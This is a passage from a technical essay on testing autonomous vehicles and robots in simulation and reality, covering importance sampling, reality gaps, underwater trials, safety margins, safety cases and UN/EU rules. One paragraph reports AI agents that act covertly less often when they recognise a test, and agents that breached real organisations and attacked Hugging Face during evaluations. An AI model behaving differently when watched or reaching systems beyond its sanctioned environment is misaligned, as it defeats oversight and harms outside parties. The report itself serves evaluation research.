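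RAPT and falsification searches are designed to find failures, so failures are far more common in their tests than in operation. Dividing the number of failures by the number of runs would therefore overestimate the failure rate in operation.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous conditions, but corrects for this afterwards. The tester draws environments from a different distribution, *q*(*e*), in which failures are more common, and gives each run the weight

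w(e) = p(e)/q(e)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. If a condition is 50 times as common in the simulation as in reality, each failed run in that condition has a weight of 1/50.

If fog and slick roads are independent, 0.5% of drives at site A in the earlier example have both, and the car crashes on all of these. Suppose the tester simulates fog and a slick road independently, each on half the drives, so that a quarter of the drives have both. Each crash then has a weight of 0.005/0.25 = 0.02. In 1,000 runs there are about 250 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 250 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.5%. The standard error is about 5.5% of the estimate. Random sampling without weights would need about 66,000 runs for the same precision.

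The saving can be far greater for rarer failures. If a tester could choose *q* so that half of all runs failed, and every failure had the same weight, 100 runs would be enough to estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10%. Choosing such a *q* would require knowing in advance exactly where the failures are.

Testers can improve *q* gradually with the cross-entropy method, which Elimelech and colleagues list among the techniques for falsification. The method simulates a batch of environments, selects those in which the system came closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them and draws the next batch from it. After a few rounds, many of the runs fail, and the tester can use the final distribution for importance sampling. But the tester has to assume a shape for the distribution. If they assume a single peak and the system fails in two separate regions, the search may settle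 on one and miss the other.

#### When the sampling misses a region

Suppose the car at site A also crashes in low sun, which occurs on another 0.2% of drives. The true failure rate is then 0.7%. The tester does not know about this problem and has chosen a *q* in which low sun occurs on only 0.001% of drives. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 runs will include no low sun, in which case the estimate will be about 0.5%, with the same small standard error as before.

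In the remaining 1% of cases, a low-sun crash appears. Its weight is 0.002/0.00001 = 200, so this one crash raises the estimate by 20 percentage points. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester who uses it once will almost certainly get a figure that is too low, and will occasionally get one that is far too high. If *q* excludes low sun completely, no number of runs will reveal the error.

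Testers can guard against this by drawing some of the environments, say 10%, from the real distribution *p*. No weight can then be greater than 10. In the low-sun example, the chance of seeing at least one such crash in 1,000 runs rises from 1% to about 19%, and a single crash would raise the estimate by about 1 percentage point. That is still a large error, but it would alert the tester to a problem the first design would probably have missed. A broad search like RAPT's beforehand also helps, because it may find failure regions the tester did not expect.

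In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng, Sun and colleagues combined importance sampling with reinforcement learning to test a driverless car. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and removed uneventful moments from the training data so that training focused on the rare informative ones. They then tested a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. They estimated that the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times as fast as testing in naturally behaving traffic. This estimate comes from one car and one traffic model, so it may not apply to others.

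When a system moves to a new site, testers can reuse the old runs by reweighting them. For site B, where fog and slick roads occur together on 9% of drives, each crash in the 1,000 runs from site A counts as 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 instead of 0.02. The new weights are accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate them are. If testers assume fog and slick roads are independent when the two are linked, the estimate will be wrong, and running more simulations will make it look more precise without correcting it.

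## Whether simulated sensitivities hold in the real world

A simulation can show a sensitivity that the real system does not have, or miss one that it has. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call a failure that appears only in the simulator a "false alarm". When the simulator misses a real failure, the result is "false confidence", which is worse because it can put an unsafe car on the road.

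### Three kinds of error

A simulated sensitivity may not hold in the real world if the environment model is wrong, for example because its fog is too thin or its currents run the wrong way. The model of the system's response may also be wrong, for example because the simulated car brakes harder than the real one. Or both models may be right, but the simulator leaves out one of the ways the surroundings act on the system.

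Simulations of bad weather often leave out some of the ways weather affects sensors. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) separates the primary effect of rain and fog on radar and lidar, a weaker signal, from secondary effects such as drops on the sensor, stray reflections and changes in how strongly objects reflect. Many models include only the weaker signal, and few of those that include secondary effects have been checked against real measurements. A simulator without secondary effects could model the rain and the lidar accurately and still miss a failure caused by water on the lidar's cover.

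Whatever algorithm it uses, a search for critical scenarios reveals only dangers that depend on the chosen parameters and that the simulator computes accurately, as Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*.

When a real test contradicts the simulation, the tester can narrow down the cause by recording the real conditions and rerunning the simulation with them. If the results now agree, the environment model was wrong. If they still disagree, the tester can feed the recorded sensor readings to the simulated controller. If that controller gives the same commands as the real one, the error must be in the simulated sensors, the simulated motion or a connection that the simulation leaves out.

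### Right on average, wrong at the boundary

Suppose a simulator gives the fog-and-friction car 10 metres too much room in fog and 10 metres too little in clear air. If half the tests are in fog, these errors cancel, and the average distance left over when the car stops is correct. But in fog the simulated car stops in time whenever the friction coefficient is above 0.34, while the real car needs 0.41. On a foggy road with a coefficient of 0.37, the simulated car stops with 5 metres to spare, and the real one hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h.

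A much smaller error can spoil a test of a boundary. Suppose the real distances left over are spread evenly between −20 and 80 metres, where a negative distance means a crash, and the simulator adds 2 metres to each. The simulator would still correctly predict whether the car crashes in 98% of randomly chosen scenarios. But to test the boundary, a tester would pick two scenarios close to it, such as ones with simulated distances of 1 metre and −1 metre. The real distances would be −1 and −3 metres, so the car would crash in both real tests and there would seem to be no boundary.

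An error moves a boundary further where the outcome changes more slowly. For the car in fog, a change of 0.01 in friction changes the stopping distance by about 1.2 metres near the boundary, so a 2-metre error in stopping distance moves the boundary by less than 0.02. If stopping distance changed a tenth as fast with friction, the same error would move the boundary ten times as far.

This calculation fails where behaviour changes abruptly. Neurohr and colleagues note that scenario-based testing often assumes that slightly different conditions lead to slightly different behaviour. They doubt that this holds for machine-learning perception, because a minor change in input can mislead it. In the earlier haze example, the car braked for a lorry with a detection score of 0.51 but not for one with 0.49. Even a simulator that reproduced these scores to within 0.02, which is very good by most standards,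 couldn't predict whether that car would brake.

### Five boundaries tested on the water

In November 2017, Mullins and his colleagues tested boundaries predicted by their search tool, RAPT, on a real underwater vehicle at the US Navy's site in Keyport, Washington. The vehicle was an Iver2, about 1.5 metres long and 27 kilograms in weight, with one thruster and four fins. It had no sonar for detecting obstacles, and the team had no suitable way to put large ones in the water. They therefore used virtual no-go areas, which the vehicle detected with a simulated sonar.

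The mission was a smaller version of the simulated survey described earlier, and each run took less than half an hour. RAPT varied 13 factors, including the start time (and so the tide), the time window for transmitting data, the positions of the no-go areas and the initial battery charge. The vehicle completed its tasks in 93% of the about 123,000 valid simulated runs but broke a safety rule in 57% of them.

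The range allowed only 24 runs on the water. Most pairs of scenarios on either side of a boundary were uninteresting because the vehicle did nearly the same thing in both, except that it clipped a no-go area in one. The team therefore looked for boundaries in more detailed scores, such as whether the vehicle reached a particular waypoint. They chose the five boundaries they considered most relevant and easiest to reproduce, with one pair of scenarios for each, and planned to run every scenario twice.

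Before the trials, the team simulated about 2,000 slightly altered versions of each of the ten chosen scenarios and found that three of the five pairs were also close to other boundaries. In the third pair, for example, very small differences in the length of the transmission window determined whether the vehicle surveyed one, two or three areas. For the third and fourth pairs, they prepared spare versions with the two scenarios further apart.

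| Boundary | Behaviour on either side of it | Result on the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No-go collision | enters a no-go area close to its waypoint, or stays out | as predicted |
| 2. Waypoint abort | gives up a waypoint near a no-go area, or heads for it and enters the area | the predicted change occurred, but the rest of the route differed |
| 3. Mission abort | finishes the survey, or leaves early to transmit | no change in the original pair, but it appeared in the spare versions |
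| 4. Mission return | resumes the survey after transmitting, or goes home | no change in the original pair; it appeared after a cut in one scenario's battery charge, but the vehicle went home earlier than predicted |
| 5. Transmission first | transmits first and completes the mission, or surveys first and runs short of energy | as predicted, but unsafe weather allowed only one run of the pair |

Mullins gives two reasons for the differences. The tide data supplied for the simulation had almost no relationship to the real currents, which is an error in the environment model. The vehicle also moved at a different speed than in the simulation, which is an error in the response model. Mullins says in one place that it was faster and in others that it was slower, so it is unclear which is correct. Overall, the vehicle behaved as though its time windows were later and its battery fuller than in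 the simulation.

The trials do not show how much each error contributed. A stronger thruster and a following current both increase a vehicle's speed over the ground, so separating their effects would require measuring its speed through the water as well.

Mullins calls the combined effect "execution bias" and treats it as a shift of all the boundaries in the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulated vehicle resumes its survey if it starts with more than 15% battery, but the real one needs only 13%. Testing the real vehicle at 14.5% and 15.5% would show no change, because it would resume the survey both times. Lowering the first value to 12% would show a change, but the tester would know only that the boundary lies between 12% and 14.5%, a wider range than the one-point range found in simulation.

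The third and fourth pairs are therefore good evidence that these boundaries exist, but not that RAPT located them correctly. By a strict count, two of the five predictions held in full, one held in part and two needed adjustment. Mullins concludes that the team had predicted the behaviour in every scenario, either in the original search or in the altered versions. This success is weaker than it sounds because the altered versions predicted several different behaviours for some scenarios.

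The choice of boundaries also favoured success. The team left out some caused by software faults with a random element, because testing them properly would have taken more time than they had. The obstacles were virtual and the sonar was simulated, so the trials did not test whether the vehicle would detect real objects. The trials also covered only boundaries that RAPT had predicted, so they were unlikely to reveal one that existed in the water but not in the simulator.

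Even so, the trials tested the simulator better than 24 randomly chosen runs would have. Most random runs would have been far from any boundary, where a simulator with the wrong tides can still predict the right outcome.

### Running the same tests in simulation and reality

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real tests of driving systems. Of these, 132 directly compared simulated results with matching real ones, but most studies did not measure whether the car passed the test. Sensor or perception results were reported in 107 studies, and the car's speed or path in 96. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass-or-fail results or how often the automated system had to hand back control.

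This matters because a simulator can give the right or wrong verdict whether its images are realistic or crude. Studies that measure several of these things are more useful, but Lambertenghi and colleagues found only 61, and caution that even these do not show which discrepancies change a verdict.

Agreement between verdicts can also be misleading. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios both in a simulator and on a track, with these results:

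| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 3 |
| Passes in simulation | 8 | 87 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 89% of scenarios, but the simulator found only two of the ten real failures. Testers often retest only the simulated failures on the track. Here, that would show that three of the five were false alarms, but it would not reveal the eight failures that the simulator missed. To find those, testers also have to track-test scenarios that the car passed in simulation.

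If no track is available, testers can at least compare simulators. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the driving system Autoware.Universe passed only six of 14 simulated scenarios in a test of basic driving skills. The scenarios it failed included another vehicle cutting in and a vehicle merging into a roundabout. Any of the eight failures could have been caused by a fault in the software or by the simulator itself.

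*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running such scenarios in three simulators and treating a failure as a true defect if it occurs in all of them. This should remove many false alarms caused by one simulator's quirks, but it can't remove errors that all three share. If none of them models water on a sensor, for example, they will all give the same wrong result.

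### Rain and fog

Evidence about weather is particularly scarce. Only three of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review used a chamber that makes artificial rain, fog or spray. Most other research on this question checks the simulated sensor without a car that acts on its readings.

*A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* compares the signal and the resulting set of points from a simulated lidar with those from a real one. The signal measures are how much the rain or fog weakens the returning pulse and how far the pulse stands out from the noise. The measures for the points are the detection rate, the false detection rate and the error in distance. The simulated and real results match well if the simulated and real rain have the same distribution. Even if the lidar model is good, its predictions for a particular road therefore depend on a correct model of the rain there.

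Alavi, Illing and Campean (2025), in *Quantifying automotive lidar system uncertainty in adverse weather*, checked their lidar models against published measurements and then used the models in the CARLA simulator to predict performance in all weather conditions. The measurements directly support the predictions for weather similar to that in which they were taken, but the predictions for rarer weather assume that the formulas still hold.

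The US Army Engineer Research and Development Center (ERDC) has a simulation laboratory for driverless vehicles. In *Modeling and Simulation of Autonomous Vehicular Systems at ERDC*, Song, Gates and Fairley (2025) describe how the laboratory checks each component before the whole system. In their view, once a model has been shown to work in normal conditions, it can be extended to rain, fog and dust.

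Checking components first makes it easier to locate an error, but success in normal weather is weak evidence about fog. Suppose a lidar model uses exp(−4βd) instead of exp(−2βd), so its signal weakens twice as fast as it would in real fog. On a clear day with a visibility of 10 kilometres, the model's return from 50 metres is only 3% too weak, which a test might miss, because there is hardly any fog to weaken the signal. In dense fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the return is 400 times too weak. The Navy's torpedo simulator had a similar problem, because real firings were lacking in the waters that were hardest to model.

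### Allowing for the simulator's error

A tester who can't remove a simulator's error can measure it and demand a larger safety margin. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of choosing this margin. Both require running the model and the real system in the same environments.

The standard simulation metric, dₐ, is the greatest distance between the model's path and the real path at any moment, in any environment and with any permitted controller. If the model stays more than dₐ away from every obstacle, the real system cannot touch one, because it is never further than dₐ from the model. The tester therefore enlarges every obstacle and shrinks every target area by dₐ, and calls an environment safe only if the model can still do its task there.

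This rule can exclude many environments that are actually safe, because it counts harmless differences. If the real car always stops 10 metres earlier than the model, dₐ is 10 metres, although the model's error is on the safe side. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose a second metric, which uses only runs in which the model met the requirement and the real system broke it:

d_b = the largest margin by which the model passed in any of these runs

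The car that always stops earlier than its model has no such runs, so its d_b is zero. For the simulator that is 10 metres too generous in fog and 10 metres too strict in clear air, d_b is about 10 metres. Requiring a 10-metre margin in every simulated test moves the boundary in fog back to its true friction coefficient of 0.41. In clear air, it moves the boundary to 0.29, although the real car can cope with anything above 0.23. The margin therefore excludes some safe roads in clear air as well as the dangerous ones in fog. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no smaller uniform margin would be safe.

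In one example, a drone has to stay between the floor and the ceiling, but its model has the wrong value for the drone's thrust. When the model underestimated the thrust, dₐ was 0.30 and d_b was 0. When the model overestimated the thrust, and so was too optimistic, dₐ was again 0.30 and d_b was 0.1.

The other example is a car that has to stay within half a metre of the centre of its lane, behind another car that may hide the lane markings. The model was a simple bicycle model without a camera. In 2,964 environments, the controller that worked for the model also worked for the car in 2,519 and failed in 445, or 15%. The resulting d_b was 0.34 metres, so the model has to stay within 0.16 metres of the centre. This is a serious drawback, since it excludes every test that starts more than 0.16 metres off centre, and the tests allowed starts up to 0.2 metres off.

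Ghosh and colleagues examined the 445 failures and traced them to the car's perception. In one, the car ahead covered the right-hand marking, and the image software mistook the left-hand marking for the middle one. The bicycle model could not have predicted this because it did not include any effect of the other car on the steering. The metric still accounted for this effect because it is based on the full system's behaviour, whatever the cause.

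The number of runs comes from the formula

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

After testing in N randomly drawn environments, the tester can be at least 1 − β confident that the margin is too small in at most a share ε of environments drawn the same way. Ghosh and colleagues chose an ε of 1% and a β of one in a million, which requires 2,964 runs. They could do so many because their "real" systems were themselves simulated. With the 24 runs available at Keyport, the tester could be 95% confident only that the margin is too small in at most 33% of environments.

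### What a few real tests can establish

The simplest result that a tester can hope for is a series of real tests without a failure. If the system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1% after 300 tests without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. By the same rule, bounding the rate at one fatal event in 10 billion miles requires the 30 billion fatality-free miles mentioned earlier.

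The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose the fog-and-friction car makes 300 test drives at site A, where fog and slick roads coincide on 0.5% of drives. It has a 22% chance of completing all 300 without a crash. If it does, the tester reports a failure rate of at most 1%, which is true at site A. At site B, where fog and slick roads coincide on 9% of drives, the same car crashes at nine times the reported limit.

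About 15 of the 300 drives were in fog, so the bound for fog alone is roughly 20%. At most one or two were in fog on a slick road, too few to support a useful conclusion about that combination.

The tests must also be independent. If all 300 drives take place in one dry week, they are hardly better evidence about the effect of weather than a single drive. The bound also does not apply to tests like those at Keyport, where the team chose scenarios because they were close to a boundary.

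All of this assumes that a system responds the same way in a test as in operation. That may not be true of AI software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes recognised a test and were less likely to act covertly when they did. An agent's belief that it is being tested is therefore an environmental factor too, and testers who can't remove it may underestimate how often the agent will misbehave in use. Testers can also be wrong about which systems an agent can reach. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A technical report that OpenAI published that August covers an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,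 during a cybersecurity evaluation. In these cases, the testers had assumed that the agents could reach only the test environment.

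## How the results set operating limits and safety arguments

Engineers who know that a car crashes in fog on a slick road can improve the car, exclude that combination of conditions from its operational design domain (ODD), restrict how the car drives in it, or have the car detect it while driving and fall back to something safer, such as pulling over.

### Choosing a limit

At 20 m/s, the fog-and-friction car needed 78 metres to stop but detected the obstacle at only 60, so a lower speed would have prevented the crash. If a car detects obstacles at distance D and takes *t* seconds to react, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

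v = μg(√(t² + 2D/(μg)) − t)

With D at 60 metres, *t* at 0.5 seconds and a friction coefficient μ of 0.3, this gives just under 17.4 m/s, or about 62 km/h instead of 72. At that speed the car would stop right at the obstacle, so a practical limit should be lower. If the simulator may overstate the car's room by up to 10 metres, as in an earlier example, the engineers should use 50 metres for D, which lowers the limit to 15.7 m/s.

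The table compares this limit with the alternatives. The shares of drives assume that fog and slick roads are independent.

| Choice | What the car must recognise | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extend detection in fog to 78 m | nothing new | better sensors or software, and new tests |
| Never drive in fog | fog | 5% of drives at site A, 30% at site B |
| Never drive in fog on slick roads | fog and low friction | 0.5% of drives at site A, 9% at site B |
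| Stay below 17.4 m/s in all fog | fog | 75 seconds per 10 km on every foggy drive |
| Stay below 17.4 m/s in fog on slick roads | fog and low friction | 75 seconds per 10 km on fewer drives |
| Pull over when fog and a slick road coincide | fog and low friction | interrupted journeys and stationary cars |

The narrower restrictions reduce service less but require the car to recognise more conditions. Slowing down in all fog looks like the best compromise, because it adds little over a minute per 10 kilometres and works without measuring friction, provided that friction never falls below 0.3. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the car would need 163 metres to stop from 17.4 m/s, but it detects obstacles at only 100 metres even in clear air. Ice therefore has to stay outside the ODD, and the car or its operator still has to recognise it.

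### How recognition fails

The maximum friction a road can provide is hard to measure before a car needs it. A car that brakes gently, at 1 m/s², needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.1, so it slows down equally well on a dry road and a slick one. It would have to brake at over 2.9 m/s² to discover that the road provides no more than 0.3, and it may not brake that hard until an emergency. Temperature, rain and reports from other cars give only indirect evidence about the road under the tyres.

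A driving system can also fail to detect fog. Its camera needs a suitable distant object in view to estimate visibility, and an empty road at night may not have one. The American investigation of Tesla concerns a suspected failure of this kind.

The car may recognise fog correctly but too late to stay within its speed limit. Suppose it enters a bank of fog at 20 m/s, takes two seconds to recognise it and then slows at 1 m/s². It travels 40 metres before it begins to slow and another 49 before it reaches its fog speed limit of 17.4 m/s, so it is over the limit for 89 metres. Forecasts and roadside sensors can give earlier warning, but a forecast for the whole city may miss fog in one valley.

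Rules that depend on two conditions fail more often than rules that depend on one. If the car recognises fog 95% of the time and a slick road 95% of the time, independently, it recognises both only 90% of the time. At site B, it would then drive too fast in fog on a slick road on about 0.9% of all drives. If the speed limit applied in all fog, this would happen on 0.45% of drives.

False alarms also matter, and their consequences depend on how the car responds. A car that slows down because it wrongly detects fog arrives a little late, but one that stops may block a junction, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. Stopping is therefore not always the safer fallback.

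### Calculating which deviations are safe

For software with a limited number of states, engineers can calculate exactly how far its surroundings can depart from what its designers expected without the software becoming unsafe. They start with a model of the normal environment, which consists of states and the steps between them. A "deviation" is a set of extra steps, such as a person pressing a key at an unexpected moment. The system is robust to a deviation if it still satisfies its safety property when these steps are possible. Removing steps cannot make a safe system unsafe, because it only reduces what the environment can do.

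The calculation produces Δ, the set of the largest safe deviations. A safe deviation counts as largest if adding any other step to it would make a failure possible. The algorithm first allows every conceivable step and identifies the combinations of states in which the property would be broken. It then removes extra steps, but never normal ones, until the system can no longer reach those combinations. Different choices of steps to remove lead to different largest deviations. Checking every possible deviation separately would be impractical for most models, since 40 extra steps can form over a trillion sets. The algorithm is faster, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the model.

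One case study is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw led to several fatal overdoses. In the normal routine, a nurse chooses an X-ray or electron beam at a terminal, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and fires. The safety property is that an X-ray beam never fires unless a part called the flattener is in place. Models of the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, satisfy this property as long as the nurse follows the routine, so an ordinary check finds no difference between them.

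The calculation of Δ finds a difference between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 when the nurse selects the electron beam, then moves back up the screen and changes the selection to X-ray. The Therac-20 remains safe because a hardware interlock blocks the beam until the flattener has rotated into position. The Therac-25 had no such interlock, so a nurse who worked quickly could fire the beam before the flattener was in position. In the model, a software change that blocks the keyboard until the turntable is in position makes the Therac-25 as robust as the Therac-20.

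The environment in this example is a nurse at a keyboard, but weather can be modelled in the same way if it has only a few states. For the fog-and-friction car, the calculation would permit any sequence of weather in which fog and a slick road never coincide. This is a proven operating limit, which no number of test drives can provide. However, the proof holds only for the model, and a model that treats fog as either present or absent does not show the density at which the car starts to fail. The method also does not account for exposure, so it cannot estimate how often a deviation will occur.

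### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work of building one into eight stages. Their method dates from 2022, and the July 2026 version mainly revises the last stage. The table applies it to the fog-and-friction car:

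| Stage | Example for the car |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | roads with friction of at least 0.3, and fog in which the car detects obstacles at 60 m or more |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | a stationary obstacle in fog on a slick road |
| 3. Safe operating concept | drive at no more than 17 m/s in fog |
| 4. Safety requirements | recognise fog within a set time |
| 5. Design | divide this requirement between the sensors and the software |
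| 6. Hazardous failures | dirt on a camera hides the fog |
| 7. Operation outside the context | recognise thicker fog or ice, and stop in a safe place |
| 8. Verification | simulations, track tests and road tests |

The overall claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. SACE splits this into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. For the second, engineers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions and has a strategy for keeping risk low while outside it. Even if a developer excludes ice from the ODD, the safety case therefore still has to cover what happens when the car encounters it.

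SACE also requires evidence for the inputs to the argument, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. A search that finds the crash in fog on a slick road is good evidence that this scenario belongs on the list, but weak evidence that the list is complete.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means, and their method covers only work done before deployment. It covers how a system interacts with others around it, but not the additional risks of several systems working together. The queue for remote help during the San Francisco power cut could easily be an example of those omitted risks.

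ISO 21448, the standard on triggering conditions, sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers aim to reduce the hazardous ones, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Finding the fog-and-friction crash in simulation turns an unknown hazard into a known one, and an effective speed limit then makes the scenario harmless. The standard's remedies for known hazards include improving the system, restricting its function and handing control to a driver. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so restricting its function matters more.

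The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists automated boundary testing as a method for planning tests. It recommends extensive simulation alongside live tests, with data analysis to validate the models. It also recommends runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the system in operation and intervenes when it approaches a limit. One reason for these recommendations is that AI components whose workings are hidden can behave unpredictably in untested scenarios. Another is that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers. The guidebook is not a directive, so a military programme can depart from it.

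### UN and EU rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within a defined ODD. These include systems that sometimes require a driver to take over, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

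The rules exist in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in July that the regulation would come into force in about a month. But under the official UN notification (2026), dated 30 July, governments have six months to object. Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

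Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case and show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A proposal of 10 June 2026, listed on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*ADS*, 2026), would also require them to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools. The makers of the fog-and-friction car, for example, might have to disclose that their simulated fog is uniform and that no water settles on the simulated sensors. An assessor could then ask for real tests in patchy fog and with wet sensors.

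The UN rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits systems whose behaviour depends on their surroundings, because a fixed set of tests would cover only a few combinations of conditions, and manufacturers could tune their cars to those tests. However, it depends heavily on assessors knowing enough to challenge a manufacturer's argument.

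Governments were still discussing important details in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper on open questions about what a car must do and record after it leaves its ODD. Another British paper suggests possible new requirements for cars that expect remote help and don't receive it, as happened in San Francisco. According to a third, some of the requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, an official of the international motoring federation calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

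The United States has not yet decided how to use the global rules. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft to help form the government's position. The agency is also updating its own voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments on the topics until 31 July 2027.

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles. Under these rules, manufacturers have been able to sell such vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. The EU intends to lift this limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, sets the technical requirements for this.

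Valet parking, which has a maximum speed of 30 km/h, shows how much a low speed limit can reduce sensitivity to the surroundings. At that speed, the car in the fog-and-friction example stops in about 9 metres on a dry floor and 16 metres on a slick one. The difference is 7 metres, compared with 42.5 metres at 72 km/h. Some sensitivity remains, so the required tests include placing the smallest person or object that the car is designed to detect behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps.

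The European Commission also allows a car that only appears to have left its ODD, perhaps because of a temporary positioning error, to continue as soon as it has confirmed that it is still inside. Without this rule, every positioning error could leave a car stranded on a ramp. For the wider EU rules, the Commission's research centre, the JRC (2025), has published guidance on defining the ODD and on the tests that approval authorities carry out.

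### Moving to a new place

Before an operator opens in a new city, it should compare the conditions there with those it has tested, including combinations and extremes. Suppose weather records for site B show that on 2% of drives, fog would cut the car's detection distance for obstacles to 40 metres. The earlier tests only went down to a detection distance of 60 metres, so they don't cover these drives. On a slick road, the speed limit for 40 metres is 13.9 m/s, or 50 km/h. The operator could rule out driving in such fog at first and allow it after testing the car at the lower speed.

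Waymo, for example, opened in Denver in September 2026 before it had covered all the local conditions, and it was still testing its cars in snow two months later. It can suspend the service when snow is forecast, but a clean record from the remaining days would then be evidence of how the cars cope with Denver's streets and drivers, but not of how they cope with its winter.

Once a site opens, the operator can check the environment model long before there are enough crashes to analyse. At site B, the model predicts that fog and slick roads coincide on 9% of drives, so the cars should log about 90 such drives in the first 1,000, give or take 9 if the drives are spread over enough days to be independent. If they log 150, the two conditions are probably linked, and the operator should recalculate the risk. By contrast, if one drive in a thousand includes a stationary obstacle, even a car without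 a speed limit would crash only about once in 11,000 drives.

Near misses are another early signal. In a European Commission analysis summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, researchers tested such indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash is paired with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identifies the crash about 88% of the time, and the time to collision about 83%. These results are useful, but the records come from human drivers, and an automated car may keep a steady distance until it fails to detect something. Crashes are also so rare that most alarms from such an indicator would be false.

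When the cars meet something the environment model lacks, engineers can add it to the model, search the conditions around it and revise the limits. After Waymo's flood incident in April, for example, a useful model would need to vary water depth and the road's speed limit together. The UN rules will help by requiring manufacturers to report serious occurrences in service. For valet parking, the European Commission also requires a procedure for assessing planned changes to the ODD, so an operator can't extend the service to another type of car park just because it worked well in the first.

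### Whether narrow limits hide weaknesses

Narrow operating limits can hide weaknesses without removing them. A car that never drives in fog can build up a good record even if it would perform badly there. The weakness appears when a forecast is wrong or the operator widens the limits, and by then the good record may have made people less careful. Excluding a condition can also move the risk elsewhere. If driverless taxis stop running in fog, some of their passengers will drive themselves through it.

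The main argument for narrow limits is that they make a safety claim testable. A single test can disprove the claim that "the car stops for a stationary obstacle in fog at up to 17 m/s, if it can detect the obstacle at 60 metres and the friction coefficient is at least 0.3". A broad claim such as "the car is safe in bad weather" is too vague to refute, because the car's maker can always describe the weather in which it crashed as exceptional.

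Narrow operating limits also match the safety claim to the evidence. If a car completes 3,000 drives at site A without a crash, only about 15 of them will have been in fog on a slick road. A developer who keeps that combination in the operational design domain (ODD) is claiming the car is safe there from about 15 drives. Excluding it limits the claim to what the other 2,985 or so drives can support.

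This is a good argument for starting with narrow limits, but it depends on two conditions. The car or its operator must be able to tell when a limit applies, because otherwise the car could keep driving in conditions the limit was meant to exclude. Developers must also keep testing beyond the limits, in simulation or on a closed track, so that they know what will happen when a car leaves them.

Outsiders need to know how often the operating limits keep the cars off the road. At site B, a car that never drives in fog would miss 30% of drives. Human drivers mostly still drive in fog, so a fair comparison of crash rates would have to leave out their crashes in fog.
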